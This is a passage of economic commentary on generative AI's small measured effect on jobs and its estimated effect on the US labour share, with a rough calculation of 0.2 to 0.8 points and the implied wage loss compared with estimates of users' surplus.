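Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, find that AI's effects on the labour market have been small and mixed so far, with some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. They also think that most of the recent rise in productivity growth began before generative AI spread, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Younger users value AI less than older users do, so the workers who seem to have lost most so far are also likely to gain less as users.

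Smith wrote earlier in 2026 that AI had had no detectable negative effect on the job market, though he said this could change. Krugman has become somewhat less pessimistic about AI shifting income from labour to capital, but more worried about what it will do to the pay for many valuable skills. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues shows why the worry about skills matters even if total labour income does not fall.

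The approximation from their model gives a rough size for AI's effect on the labour share. For mid-2026, they estimate that AI could affect 14% of work and that people used it for about 10% of that, or 1.4% of all work. If AI replaced the worker in half of those uses, and half as many new tasks appeared, the fall would be

60 × 0.014 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.2 points

Under the harshest assumptions, 90% replacement and no new tasks, AI's replacement of workers would lower the labour share by about 0.8 points. The official labour share has fallen by 2.6 points since early 2025, so this replacement would explain somewhere between a twelfth and a third of the drop.

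The true effect could be larger. Korinek and colleagues call their 14% estimate conservative, partly because they use data from late 2025. The calculation also leaves out the returns on data centres, which S&P Global considers important. Still, the estimate fits other evidence that most of the fall has different causes, including the new tariffs.

If AI has lowered the labour share by 0.2 points, workers have lost about $68 billion a year before counting any extra output. The $183 billion estimate of users' surplus, taken at face value, exceeds that loss, but the lower estimate of $25 billion does not. If the fall is 0.8 points, the loss is about $240 billion, more than even the highest published estimate of the surplus.
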